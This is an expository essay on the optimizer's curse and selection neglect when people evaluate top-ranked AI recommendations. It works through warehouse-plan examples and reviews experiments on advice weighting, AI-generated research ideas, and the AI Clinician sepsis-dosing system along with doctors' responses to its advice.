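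The case for following a confident AI depends on calibration. A calibrated probability needs no selection discount, because statements the AI rates 95% likely to be true are true 95% of the time, even if someone picks them for having the highest predictions. Raw warehouse scores don't have this property, since plans that score 179 are worth 140 on average. A reviewer who learned from fact-checking to defer to the AI would overvalue those plans by an average of 39.

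### The same weight in every case

A reviewer who gives an AI's recommendations a reasonable weight on average can still use the AI poorly by giving every recommendation the same weight. The right weight depends on what the reviewer knows. *Private information* is anything relevant that the reviewer knows and the algorithm doesn't, such as that the warehouse's largest customer is about to leave. The algorithm's figure needs correcting when the reviewer has private information, but otherwise there is little reason to depart from it if the algorithm makes better use of the facts they share.

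In *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026) hypothesized that people average their own prediction with the algorithm's, using a constant weight whether or not they have valuable private information. They call this *naïve advice weighting*. In an online experiment, participants predicted demand for 20 products and could see an algorithm's prediction for each. The results confirmed the bias, which raised prediction error by 20% to 61%. Participants stayed too close to the algorithm's prediction when they had valuable private information and strayed too far from it when they had none.

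A simple model of the warehouse shows why one weight can't suit both situations. Suppose the algorithm interprets all the shared facts correctly and predicts a saving of 150. The reviewer misreads those facts by an amount *m*, and the reviewer's private information, if there is any, changes the true saving by *p*. The reviewer's own estimate is then 150 + *p* + *m*, and averaging it with the algorithm's 150 leaves an error of

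$$\text{error} = (1 - w)\,m - w\,p$$

Putting more weight on the algorithm removes more of the reviewer's misreading of the shared facts, but also more of the reviewer's private information. The table assumes that this misreading makes the reviewer overestimate each plan's saving by 20. One plan will save 150, and the reviewer has no private information about it. The other will save only 100, because a planned aisle closure that the reviewer knows about will reduce the saving by 50.

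| Method | Estimate for the plan that saves 150 | Estimate for the plan that saves 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of 0.2 on the algorithm | 166 | 126 |
| Weight of 0.4 | 162 | 132 |
| Weight of 0.8 | 154 | 144 |
| Start from 150 and adjust only for private information | 150 | 100 |

Raising the weight from 0.4 to 0.8 moves the estimate for the ordinary plan closer to the truth and the second estimate further from it. A campaign to make reviewers "trust the AI more" would do the same. If the reviewer ignored the algorithm, the second estimate would still be 120, because the reviewer's misreading would remain. Adjusting the algorithm's figure works better than any weight, because it uses the reviewer only for what the algorithm lacks.

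Balakrishnan and colleagues tested two remedies. One, which they call feature transparency, is to tell people which inputs the algorithm uses, without explaining how it turns them into a prediction. In their second experiment, this reduced prediction error by 25%, because participants became better at judging when to depart from the algorithm and by how much. For example, someone who sees that the algorithm uses last month's sales but not a coming promotion knows to adjust for the promotion and not for the sales.

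The intervention in the third experiment was meant to stop people from averaging at all. It encouraged participants to use only their private information when deciding how far to move from the algorithm's prediction, and it reduced error by 34%.

*Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* had proposed a similar change to the question people answer. A company would ask them how much to adjust the algorithm's forecast for information the algorithm doesn't use, instead of asking for a forecast of total demand. The paper proves in simplified models that this gives more accurate predictions when human judgement contains random error. Someone who estimates only the effect of a promotion can be wrong about the promotion, but not about the rest of demand.

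These remedies suit an algorithm with a short, known list of inputs. A language model that plans a warehouse draws on its training as well as the documents it is given, so nobody can list everything that influenced its score. The AI could still report which company records it read. The reviewer would then know, for example, that it had never seen the customer contracts, but not whether it had guessed at their contents.

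Adjusting for private information also doesn't remove the effect of selection. If the top-ranked plan scores 179 and the reviewer knows of a cost of 20 that the AI missed, subtracting it from the score gives 159, which clears the hurdle of 150. Subtracting it from the shrunken estimate of 140 gives 120.

A reviewer can make the opposite mistake and treat an AI's recommendation as independent of their own opinion when both rest on the same evidence. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) analyses this as *correlation neglect*. Suppose the reviewer and the AI both estimate that a plan will save 140, and each estimate has an error with a standard deviation of 30. If the errors are independent, the best estimate is the average of the prior mean of 100 and the two estimates of 140, or about 127. If both took the number from the same order forecast,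 the second estimate adds no information and the best estimate is 120.

In Amin and colleagues' model, the harm from counting shared evidence twice depends on how much of the AI's information the person already has. With little overlap, even someone who ignores the overlap benefits from the AI's advice. With moderate overlap, a weak AI makes decisions worse and a strong one makes them better. With large overlap, it is always better to leave the decision to either the person or the AI, whichever is more accurate. These results are theoretical and assume that people continue to count shared evidence twice.

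### Low weight and the selection discount

Giving advice a low weight sometimes produces nearly the same estimate as properly correcting for selection. Suppose a reviewer's own estimate for a plan is 120, the AI's score is 179, and the reviewer gives the score a weight of 0.4, close to the experimental average. The reviewer's revised estimate is about 144.

The best estimate also takes account of the typical plan, which saves 100. The spread of true values and the AI's errors both have a standard deviation of 30. If the reviewer's errors have a standard deviation of 60 and are independent of the AI's, the reviewer's estimate deserves a quarter as much weight as each of the other two figures:

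$$\frac{4 \times 100 + 4 \times 179 + 1 \times 120}{9} \approx 137$$

The reviewer's 144 is close to this, and both numbers lead to rejection. But they are close only by luck, as changing the AI's accuracy shows.

| Standard deviation of the AI's errors | Best estimate | Estimate with a constant weight of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 179 | 144 |
| 15 | 161 | 144 |
| 30 | 137 | 144 |
| 60 | 117 | 144 |

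If the scorer makes no errors, the plan will save 179 and the reviewer rejects a good plan. The reviewer also rejects the plan when the scorer is very noisy, but probably overestimates what it will save by 27.

A change in the reviewer's own opinion can lead to a larger error. If the reviewer had estimated 170, a weight of 0.4 would give about 174, and the plan would pass easily, but the best estimate would be only 143. No weight between 0 and 1 could produce 143, because a weighted average always lies between the reviewer's estimate and the AI's, and both are higher. To reach 143, the reviewer has to include the value of a typical plan, which the usual way of taking advice leaves out.

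Selection also changes what counts as underweighting. The benchmark of 0.5 applies when the adviser is as accurate as the person advised and the advice wasn't selected for being high. Suppose a reviewer knows nothing about typical plans and can only average their own estimate and the AI's score with a fixed weight. The table shows the weight that minimizes the average squared error in the warehouse example, where the AI's errors have a standard deviation of 30.

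| Standard deviation of the reviewer's errors | Plan chosen at random | Best-scoring of 20 | Best-scoring of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| 60 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.52 |

The average weight of 0.39 that people give to AI advice is too low for a random plan and too high for the best-scoring of 20 if the reviewer is as accurate as the AI. If the reviewer's errors are twice as large as the AI's, 0.39 is too low in every column, even after allowing for selection.

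## Whether people correct for selection

A reviewer has to correct for selection deliberately, because no fixed weight on an AI's score can replace that correction. In the simplest experiments on whether people do this, participants judge several options themselves, pick the best and predict how good it will turn out to be.

### Choosing from one's own estimates

Jordan Tong, Daniel Feiler and Anastasia Ivantsova ran four such experiments for *Good Choice, Bad Judgment* (2018). *Curb Your Enthusiasm*, from the Tuck School of Business, describes one in which people read the listing sheets of six recently sold homes, picked the one they thought had sold for the most, and estimated its price. They significantly overestimated it, compared with their estimates for single houses that the researchers assigned them at random.

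The optimizer's curse therefore applied to the participants' own guesses, beyond any general optimism about house prices. If all six houses had sold for the same price and the guesses had independent errors with a standard deviation of $50,000, the highest guess would be about $63,000 too high on average.

The participants evidently shrank their guesses too little towards the price of a typical house. If they had shrunk them enough, they would still have been right on average about the randomly assigned houses, but they would not have overestimated their favourites.

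In a follow-up experiment, people already overestimated the house they would go on to choose, so a wish to justify the choice afterwards might add to the overestimate but cannot fully explain it. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *New Research From Psychological Science*, other experiments used job candidates' scores and jars of money, and people overestimated their favourites even when they had information directly signalling each option's value. The participants included managers as well as students. They overestimated by more when they had more options, when the options were closer in value and when the values were more uncertain. Smith and Winkler's theory predicts a larger overstatement under the same conditions.

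Boyle, Russo and Kim (2025), in *When deciding creates overconfidence*, trace some overconfidence to another effect of deciding, which is that people tend to read new information as favouring whichever option is already ahead. This tendency could already affect an estimate made just before the choice, so Tong's follow-up doesn't rule it out as a contributing cause.

Hajdu and Krusper (2024), in *How Does Choice Affect Beliefs?*, isolated the effect of choosing on people's estimates. Participants estimated the chance that each of two investment portfolios would pay out. Some chose one of the pair, while others received one at random. All of them had a strong hint about which portfolio was better, but only a rough guide to how good either was. Choosing widened the gap between the two estimates by 5.1 percentage points, almost entirely because people gave lower estimates for the portfolio they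 rejected. The effect disappeared when people recorded their estimates before indicating their choice. Choosing hardly raised estimates for the chosen portfolios, so this effect is unlikely to explain why Tong's participants overestimated the houses they chose.

A reviewer who picks a favourite from an AI's shortlist is in much the same position as Tong's participants, and may add their own overestimate to the AI's.

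In *From Noise to Bias* (2022), Feiler and Tong studied people who choose a new product to launch, forecast its demand and decide how much to produce. In five experiments, people's forecasts were right on average for products considered in isolation but too high for the products they chose to launch. Under some conditions, choosing the product at random would have earned more.

For example, suppose five products would each sell 100 units, and the sales forecasts have errors with a standard deviation of 30. The highest forecast averages 135, so a firm that launches that product and makes the forecast quantity makes 35 units too many on average. A firm that picks a product at random is as likely to make too few as too many, and it typically misses by only 24 units. Choosing the product with the highest forecast gains nothing here because the products are equally good. If they differed enough,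 the benefit of a better product would outweigh the overproduction.

Some of the error came from how people interpreted the information. When Feiler and Tong presented equivalent information in a more complicated form, forecasts became noisier and people overestimated the chosen products by more. Getting a second person's independent forecast for the chosen product reduced the overestimation significantly, even when both people had the same information. This is a human version of fresh re-scoring, and it helps because people misread the information in different ways.

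### When someone else does the selecting

A reviewer who receives only the top-ranked plan didn't make the selection and can't see the plans that lost. Investors are in a similar position when a fund company advertises. Koehler and Mercer (2009), in *Selection Neglect in Mutual Fund Advertisements*, found that the median performance rank of advertised funds was between the 79th and 100th percentile. A company can find such a fund without any skill. If it runs four funds that are no better than other companies' funds, the best will rank at about the 80th percentile on average, or about the 95th if it runs twenty.

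In an experiment, novice investors and financial professionals both treated advertised results as if nobody had selected them, an error Koehler and Mercer call *selection neglect*. People avoided it when the advertisement made the selection obvious. In another experiment, about a large, well-known company, a simple cue about the wider set the results came from was enough to correct the error, although skill in statistical reasoning also mattered. The professionals' mistake suggests that knowing a field well doesn't protect someone from selection neglect, so a warehouse manager may be no less prone to it than a newcomer.

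In *Everyday econometricians*, Barron, Huck and Jehiel (2023) ran an investment game with 192 people in Berlin and told them exactly how their data arose. Investors who read an advertisement, by contrast, usually have to guess how the company chose its funds. A project in the game succeeded if three ten-sided dice added up to 22 or more. An investor saw one die and then decided whether to pay €1 for a chance of winning €3.40. The stakes were a tenth of this in the first ten of the twenty rounds. Participants had to answer questions about the rules correctly before they could play.

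They could also see how past projects had turned out, but only those in which the other two members of their group had invested. In the main version of the game, each of the others had looked at a different die.

Investing pays if the chance of success is above 29%. An investor with no special taste for risk can work out from the rules alone that they should invest only on a 9 or a 10. The record makes lower numbers look worthwhile, because another investor had usually seen a high number on a second die before investing. The table shows how large the distortion is if the others invest whenever their own die shows at least 6.

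| Number on the investor's die | True chance of success | Success rate in the visible record |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10% | 20% |
| 6 | 15% | 30% |
| 7 | 21% | 40% |
| 8 | 28% | 50% |
| 9 | 36% | 60% |
| 10 | 45% | 70% |

Someone who trusts the record expects a small profit from investing on a 6 but loses an average of 49 cents each time.

Barron and colleagues found that participants relied heavily on the record and invested too optimistically, even though they knew the rules. The bias disappeared when everyone in the group looked at the same die. In that version, the earlier investors had decided using only the number that the participant could also see, so the projects with that number were a fair sample. Similarly, Senn's line for winning drugs matched the line for random picks because the selection depended only on a measurement that the analyst already had.

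In another version, a computer that could see all three dice replaced one of the group members and invested only in projects that would succeed. Participants knew this, but their bias grew, even though the computer's selection improved the record of past investments without making the next project more likely to succeed.

A warehouse reviewer who looks up how the AI's past plans turned out could make the same mistake. The better earlier reviewers were at rejecting bad plans, the more that record would lead the reviewer to overestimate a new plan that nobody has checked.

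Barron and colleagues also ran an online experiment to check that false beliefs, rather than a liking for risk, explained the result. Participants made decisions about an investment, using selected data, and about nearly identical lotteries with stated odds. One lottery had the correct odds, and another had the odds someone would infer by taking the data at face value. The researchers compared each person's decisions to see how far that person had corrected for selection. An overwhelming majority did not fully correct for it. Their errors were smaller when the process that produced the data was simpler, but still substantial.

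### Unable to correct, or not thinking of it

Selection neglect may occur because people realise they are seeing a selected sample but find the correction too hard, or because the missing cases do not come to mind. Enke (2020), in *What You See Is All There Is*, tested both explanations in experiments at the University of Bonn.

A computer drew six numbers at random from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150, and participants earned money for estimating the average of the six. Each participant saw one number, guessed whether the average was above or below 100, and then saw some of the others. After a guess of "above", the computer showed all the remaining numbers over 100 and added lower ones only if necessary to reach a minimum of three. The participants knew this rule and had passed a quiz on it.

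In one round, the numbers were 150, 110, 150, 110, 50 and 90. Participants who guessed "above" saw only the first four, which average 130. They could work out that the two hidden numbers were below 100, with an expected value of 70 each, so the best estimate was (520 + 140)/6, or 110. The median answer was 110 in a control group that saw a 70 in place of each hidden number, and 120 among participants who had to think of the hidden numbers themselves.

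Over eight rounds, the estimates of the 74 people in the main group were, on average, about halfway between the correct answer and the answer that ignores the hidden numbers. As with the average weight on advice, individuals differed widely. Among participants who followed a consistent method, 87% either corrected fully or didn't correct at all. The neglect lowered the main group's expected earnings to €6.33, compared with €10.32 for the control group. Another group saw how far off they had been on six earlier tasks and still did no better.

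Enke then varied the task to find the cause. In one version, the computer hid numbers at random, so there was no selection to correct for, and participants only had to remember that each hidden number was 100 on average. Many still averaged only the numbers they could see, so their problem can't have been the difficulty of reasoning about selection.

In other versions, Enke made the visible numbers harder to average. Correcting for the hidden numbers stayed equally easy, because a hidden number was always 70 for anyone who had guessed "above". People neglected the hidden numbers more when the arithmetic was harder, even though they spent longer on the task. The extra arithmetic seems to have kept them from thinking about what was missing. An on-screen reminder to consider the numbers that weren't shown cut the neglect by about half.

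These results strongly favour the second explanation, at least for much of the error. Koehler and Mercer's cue worked without any lesson in statistics, so they similarly argue that people understand selection well enough but tend to ignore the wider set that a sample came from. Barron and colleagues' results are harder to interpret, because a simpler process makes the correction easier to work out as well as to think of.

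A reminder removed only half of the neglect in Enke's experiment, and it would probably remove less in a warehouse. Enke's participants could work out exactly what a hidden number was worth. A reviewer who remembers that the AI ranked 19 other plans lower can't work out how much to discount the top one without knowing what a typical plan saves and how reliable the scores are.

Missing cases also can't explain the mistake Tong's participants made, since they could see all six houses. They overlooked the error in their own guesses. Showing reviewers the runners-up would remind them that the AI had rejected other plans, but they might still treat all the scores as exact.

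### A test with AI research ideas

The closest test with AI plans comes from two Stanford studies of research ideas. The first, *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024), used a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from June 2024, to propose new ways of prompting language models. The system wrote 4,000 short ideas on each of seven topics, but only about 200 per topic were distinct and the rest were close repeats. Calling a winner "the best of 4,000" would therefore have greatly overstated how many different ideas it was chosen from.

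The same model ranked the proposals by comparing them in pairs over five rounds, and a proposal earned a point for each comparison it won. The researchers took 49 of the top-ranked proposals, between 4 and 11 per topic, to match 49 ideas from human experts. The first author also picked 49 proposals from the AI's output by hand. Only 17 proposals were in both sets.

When Si and colleagues tested the AI ranker on the ideas that reviewers had rated highest and lowest, it agreed with the reviewers 53.3% of the time, barely better than the 50% expected from guessing. But the reviewers agreed with one another only 56.1% of the time.

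In the second study, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (*The Ideation–Execution Gap*, 2025) recruited 43 experts to carry out some of these ideas. Each expert chose topics and received a random idea from them. They carried out 24 AI ideas and 19 human ones, spending an average of 103 hours on each. New reviewers then rated the finished projects without knowing where the ideas had come from. The table shows average ratings out of 10 before and after the experts carried out the ideas.

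| Rating | AI ideas | Human ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 → 4.73 | 4.91 → 4.90 |
| Excitement | 5.65 → 3.90 | 4.40 → 4.48 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 → 4.13 | 4.83 → 4.78 |
| Overall | 5.38 → 3.41 | 4.60 → 3.97 |

Ratings fell significantly more for the AI ideas than for the human ideas on all four measures. The AI ideas ended up rated lower on each one, though with so few ideas the final differences could be due to chance.

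The fall resembles the optimizer's curse, but the AI's ranking can explain little of it. The ratings that fell came from human reviewers who had played no part in the ranking, so their first ratings were close to a fresh re-scoring. The ranking could have inflated those ratings only if the model and the reviewers tended to overrate the same ideas. Their agreement was only 53.3%, so any such inflation was probably small. If ratings and rankings follow bell curves, that agreement implies a correlation of roughly 0.07, and selecting the top 7 of 200 ideas would raise their average rating by about 0.2 points. The agreement figure comes from fewer than a hundred ideas, so the true effect could be two or three times as large, but that is still much smaller than the 2-point fall in the overall rating.

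The choice of which ideas to carry out may explain more. The 24 AI ideas that the experts carried out had an average initial overall rating of 5.38, compared with 4.83 for the AI's 49 top-ranked ideas and 5.32 for the first author's picks. If the 24 came from the AI's list, the random draw happened to pick ideas with high ratings, and some of those ratings were probably high by luck. If they came from the first author's list, a person with tastes like the reviewers' had already selected them.

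Starting from 4.83 instead of 5.38 reduces the overall fall from 1.98 to 1.42, so this kind of selection could account for a little over a quarter of it. The AI ideas would still have fallen about twice as far as the human ideas, which fell by 0.72 from the average of all 49.

The human ideas had gone through much less selection. Most of their writers thought of them on the spot, and on average the writers placed them in the top 43% of their own past ideas, which is close to typical. If selection caused the large falls in the AI ideas' ratings, we would expect the human ideas' ratings to fall only slightly, as they did. But the difference could also be due to who wrote the ideas. Neither study included a random sample of the 200 AI ideas, which would have separated the two causes.

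Much of the fall is probably due to problems that reviewers can't see in a proposal. In the first study, they often assumed that a method would work and judged how interesting it would be if it did. Their overall ratings correlated strongly with their ratings for excitement (0.85) and novelty (0.73) but hardly at all with feasibility (0.10). An AI that writes exciting proposals will do well with such reviewers even if the methods fail. After the experiments, reviewers could see weak results, missing comparisons and heavy computing requirements. One AI proposal had called for a dataset that does not exist.

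Changes the experts made while carrying out the projects explain little of the gap. They replaced human evaluation with cheaper automatic checks for six of the AI ideas, but leaving those six out did not shrink the gap. Reviewers thought both groups of projects had followed the original ideas about equally closely. However, the experts spent less time on the AI ideas, an average of 94 hours compared with 113 for the human ideas, which may have lowered the AI ideas' ratings somewhat.

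The reviewers in the first study couldn't discount for selection because they didn't know which ideas came from an AI, or that the AI had picked them from about 200. The two studies therefore show how inflated the first ratings were, but not whether informed reviewers would have lowered them.

They also suggest that reviewers should have applied a large discount. The correlation between an idea's overall rating before and after the work was −0.09 for AI ideas and 0.16 for human ones. Both figures are imprecise, but if the reliability of the first ratings was close to zero, a reviewer should have expected nearly every AI idea to score about 3.4 after the work, whatever its first rating.

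Claude 3.5 Sonnet is an old model. Newer ones may write ideas that hold up better and rank them more accurately, so the size of the fall is weak evidence about current systems. Experts' difficulty in judging untested proposals is less likely to have changed.

### The experiment that is still missing

No published experiment appears to vary how many candidates an AI considered and measure how much reviewers discount the winner. *Following the Preference, Missing the Optimum* (2026) varied the number of candidates but measured only the AI's choice. It gave an AI lists of rental homes that all met the user's requirements, with an explicit rule for choosing between them. The AI picked the cheapest home 93.7% of the time from lists of ten, but only 53.5% of the time from lists of eighty. A reviewer who is told that an AI chose its recommendation from 80 options therefore can't assume it is the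 best of them, even when the options can be compared on price alone.

*Central Tendency Bias in Human Selection of AI-Generated Design Variations* (2026) found that people choosing between AI-generated designs favoured those near the centre. They gave much the same reasons whether or not they had chosen a central design, which suggests that they were unaware of the bias. The study measured which designs people chose but not how good they expected them to be.

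Researchers could run the missing experiment by showing every reviewer the same warehouse plan with the same score of 179. They would tell some reviewers that the AI had written only this plan, and others that it was the best of 20 or of 1,000. The answers would need careful interpretation, because reviewers who know enough to use the shrinkage formula should give the same estimate in every group, while others could reasonably be more sceptical of a winner from a larger pool.

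To find out whether reviewers discounted by the right amount, the researchers would need plans whose actual savings are known, to compare with the reviewers' estimates. They would also need each reviewer's estimate from before the score appeared, to distinguish discounting for selection from giving little weight to advice.

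## Evidence from clinical decision support

Some medical AI systems compare many treatments for a patient and recommend the one with the best predicted outcome. Researchers have tested how doctors respond to such recommendations and to AI advice on diagnosis. These doctors know their field, so their position is closer to a warehouse manager's than to that of someone guessing a stranger's weight. But most of these experiments measure how much doctors trust an AI, and a doctor can distrust an AI without adjusting for the fact that the recommended treatment was selected for its high prediction.

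### How the AI Clinician picks a dose

In sepsis, the body's reaction to an infection damages its own organs. Doctors treat it partly with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, and they disagree widely about how much of each to give. *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) describes a system that recommends doses of both every four hours.

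The system learned from the records of 17,083 intensive-care admissions in Boston. A program sorted each four-hour stretch of a patient's stay into one of 750 states, based on 48 measurements such as blood pressure and laboratory results. Five levels of fluid and five of vasopressor gave 25 possible treatments. The system gained 100 points if a patient survived 90 days and lost 100 if the patient died.

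The system then estimated a value for each treatment *a* in each state *s*:

$$Q(s,a) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\left[R(s') + 0.99 \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right]$$

Here *P* is the share of past patients given treatment *a* in state *s* who then moved to state *s′*, and *R* is the reward, which is zero until the patient survives or dies. The system recommends the treatment with the highest *Q*. To limit the danger, Komorowski and colleagues left out treatments that doctors had rarely used in a given state.

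Every recommendation is therefore the treatment with the highest of up to 25 noisy value estimates, so the optimizer's curse applies to its estimated value. The formula also uses the highest estimate at every later step, so an overestimate for tomorrow's treatment raises the estimate for today's.

Komorowski and colleagues then made a second selection. They built 500 versions of the system from different random samples of the Boston patients and estimated how well each would have done with the patients left out of its sample. They kept the version with the highest lower confidence limit, a cautious estimate of its value. This rule favours versions with precise estimates, but the highest of 500 lower limits is still likely to be too high. If the versions were equally good and their errors independent, the winner would be overestimated by about three standard deviations. The actual overestimate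 was probably smaller, because the versions shared many patients and therefore many errors.

They next tested the chosen version on 79,073 admissions from 128 other hospitals. That version's median estimated value was 84.5, compared with 56.9 for the doctors' actual treatment. No data from these patients had been used to build the system, so the test was a form of re-scoring on fresh data. Taken at face value, the difference means following the AI would have prevented more than half of the deaths. Yet according to the same paper, 10 to 15 years of attempts to find new treatments for sepsis had all failed. A reader who used those failures as a prior would greatly shrink the estimate.

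### Why critics doubted the estimate

Nobody had treated a patient on the AI's advice, so Komorowski and colleagues had to estimate its value from patients whom doctors had treated in their own way. They used *importance sampling*, which gives more weight to patients whose treatment happened to match the AI's recommendations. A patient's weight is

$$w = \prod_t \frac{\text{chance that the AI would give the dose at step } t}{\text{chance that doctors would give that dose}}$$

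The AI's estimated value is the weighted average of the patients' outcomes. If the AI always gives the recommended dose, a single disagreement makes a patient's weight zero and excludes them from the average.

Few patients pass this filter. If doctors agree with the AI on 70% of decisions, independently each time, they agree on all 13 decisions for only about 1% of patients. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) measured this problem for a similar sepsis system in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*. Of 3,855 test patients, only about 25 counted towards the estimate, and they had stayed in intensive care for an average of 3.7 four-hour periods, compared with 13 for patients in general. The paper's coauthors included Komorowski, Celi and Faisal of the AI Clinician team.

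The AI Clinician team softened the rule by assuming that the system would give some other dose 1% of the time. This keeps every patient in the calculation, but a patient whose doctor disagreed with the system once has very little influence on it. If the 1% is spread evenly over the other 24 treatments, the recommended one is still over 2,000 times as likely as any of them.

The patients who remain are also unlike the rest. Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) pointed out in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* that in most of the 500 versions, a policy of never giving either drug scored higher than the doctors did. Gottesman and colleagues saw the same thing in their data and explained that the only patients who match a no-drug policy are those whose doctors gave them no drugs, and who were less ill to begin with.

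In *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019), Komorowski, Celi and colleagues replied that this bias could not explain their system's high estimated value. They argued that an AI that gained by matching healthy patients would recommend no drugs, whereas theirs recommended vasopressors more often than doctors gave them. They also objected that Jeter's group tried to reproduce the system using a different model and only 5,366 patients, all of whom had received both drugs. Both objections are reasonable, but they don't show that the estimate is accurate. Komorowski and colleagues accepted that this kind of evaluation is very difficult and wrote that the system was nowhere near ready for use as a medical device.

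To defend the system's safety, they reported that in 513 of the 750 states, its recommendation matched more than 5% of doctors' past decisions. In the other 237 states, the recommended treatment was uncommon, so its estimated value was noisier and more likely to have come out highest by chance. Gottesman's group found an extreme case in a system they trained themselves, which tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients because the usual treatments had poor results in those patients and there were almost no data on withholding treatment.

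Some direct evidence also suggests that selection affected the AI Clinician's apparent lead. The value estimate depends on how the analyst models the doctors' behaviour. When Komorowski's team kept the chosen version fixed and tried 500 different models of the doctors, the AI's lower confidence limit exceeded the doctors' upper limit only 66.4% of the time. They explained that their selection method had discarded versions for which this modelling choice happened to produce a low value.

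Testing the winner on patients from other hospitals removed the luck of the first sample, but the second test used the same estimation method, so any bias in that method would have carried over. Possible bias also weakens the support from a second finding in those hospitals, that patients died least often when their doses matched the AI's. Gottesman and colleagues obtained a similar pattern for a policy that chose doses at random, because sicker patients receive larger doses and die more often.

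The recommended doses can also depend on arbitrary choices. When Gottesman's group sorted the same patients into 100 states several times from different random starting points, the resulting systems agreed with the first one on only 26% of treatments. *Is deep reinforcement learning ready for practical applications in healthcare* reports that another sepsis system's recommendations changed markedly with the length of the time steps, the reward and the random seed. A doctor who sees only one dose cannot tell that a rerun might have produced another. *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2019) recommends using these methods mainly to refine existing practice, since estimates are most reliable for policies close to what doctors already do.

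### What intensive-care doctors did with the doses

In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (2023), Nagendran, Festor and colleagues gave 86 intensive-care doctors patient records on a computer and asked them to prescribe both drugs. The doctors saw some records alone and the rest with either the range of doses that other doctors had given similar patients, the AI Clinician's doses, or those doses and the five measurements that best explained them.

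Doctors who saw the AI's doses changed their fluid prescriptions by an average of 90 millilitres an hour and their vasopressor prescriptions by 0.05 micrograms per kilogram per minute, compared with doctors who saw only the record. The changes were 70 and 0.04 for those who saw other doctors' doses, which could be due to chance. Adding the explanation made no clear difference, and doctors who rated the explanations useful did not follow them more closely.

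These figures cannot be read as weights on advice, because the doctors gave no first estimate before seeing the AI's dose and the measure counts a change in either direction. The experiment shows that the AI influenced prescriptions, but it cannot show whether the influence was too large, because nobody knows the right dose for these patients. The AI's doses ranked first among up to 25 treatments, but the screen showed only those doses, without a range or the values of the alternatives.

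In a second experiment, reported in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025), the researchers made some of the advice plainly bad. They put 38 doctors in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. Each doctor treated six patients, prescribing before and after seeing a recommendation. The researchers wrote all the recommendations, and two of the six were unsafe, with extreme doses of one or both drugs. In a pilot reported in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, other doctors agreed with 93% of the safe and unsafe labels.

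Doctors said they would stop 83% of the AI's unsafe dose recommendations and 29% of its safe ones if a machine were about to give the doses automatically. The paper's summary reports 92% for unsafe advice because it also counts doctors who asked for a senior colleague's opinion. A nurse then argued for the unsafe dose from a script and persuaded two of the 38 doctors, both junior.

These doctors clearly responded to the quality of the advice. But the errors they had to spot were doses far outside normal practice, and selection seldom produces such obvious errors. A treatment that ranks first because its benefit was overestimated can look ordinary. Similarly, a warehouse reviewer would reject a plan to close every loading bay, but might still believe that a sensible plan will save 179 when it will save 140.

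Unsafe recommendations would also be much rarer in practice than in the experiment. If 5% were unsafe and doctors stopped them at the same rates, only about 13% of those they stopped would be unsafe. The rest would be safe doses that the doctor disagreed with, and stopping them would do harm whenever the AI's dose was better than the doctor's.

The screen included a sentence on how much better the recommended dose was than the alternatives, according to the AI's estimates, which most approval screens leave out. Eye-tracking glasses, which worked for 19 of the doctors, showed that they looked more at the AI's screen when the advice was unsafe, but they didn't look more at the explanations or go back to the patient's chart or monitor more often. The experiment did not vary the stated margin separately, so it can't show whether a narrow margin would have made doctors more cautious.

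### One recommendation or a shortlist

*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest clinical example of a top-ranked plan. Its system finds the 100 past cases most similar to the patient's, groups them by which of 12 treatments those patients received, and recommends the treatment whose group had the lowest death rate.

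With so few cases, chance alone can make one treatment look much better than the others. Suppose the 100 cases divide evenly among five treatments and the true death rate is 20% for each. The lowest of the five observed rates will average about 10%. The recommended treatment would then appear to halve the risk of death, even though all five are equally good.

Sivaraman and colleagues estimated the system's value on 6,928 patients, using the same general method as the AI Clinician's developers, and found that overall it did better than the patients' doctors. When the plausible treatments differed widely, it did significantly worse than in other cases and lost its advantage over the doctors. It also lost its advantage in patients with abnormal results in many organ systems, but not in those who were only more severely ill. The researchers attribute the weakness to the uncertainty of complex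 cases. Uncertain estimates also make a poor treatment more likely to rank first, so choosing the top-ranked treatment may have contributed to the weaker results.

They then recruited 228 critical-care doctors and gave each four to six complex cases. One case had no AI advice. For the others, a doctor saw either a single recommended treatment, a shortlist of the best two or three, or a list of the one to three worst treatments to avoid. Five specialists had already rated every possible treatment without seeing the AI's output, and the researchers counted a choice as optimal if it had the top rating.

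| Advice | Optimal choices | Expected if doctors had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Shortlist of two or three | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Treatments to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

The advice was poor, but doctors who saw a single recommendation did far better than they would have by following it. They also did significantly better than doctors who saw treatments to avoid. They did better than the shortlist group and unaided doctors too, but those differences could be due to chance.

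Showing a treatment as the single recommendation raised the share of doctors who chose it from 8.0% to 26.8%, and this increase did not differ significantly between good and poor advice. How often they chose a neighbouring treatment, such as the recommended amount of fluid with one more or one fewer vasopressor, did vary with the quality of the advice. When the advice was good, neighbouring treatments fell from 48.7% to 21.3% of choices. When it was poor, they rose from 25.5% to 38.8%, though that rise on its own could be due to chance. Under poor advice, neighbouring treatments were optimal much more often than treatments further from the recommendation. Doctors tended to accept the AI's fluid plan and adjust the vasopressors, as doctors also did in an earlier study, *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate (2023)*.

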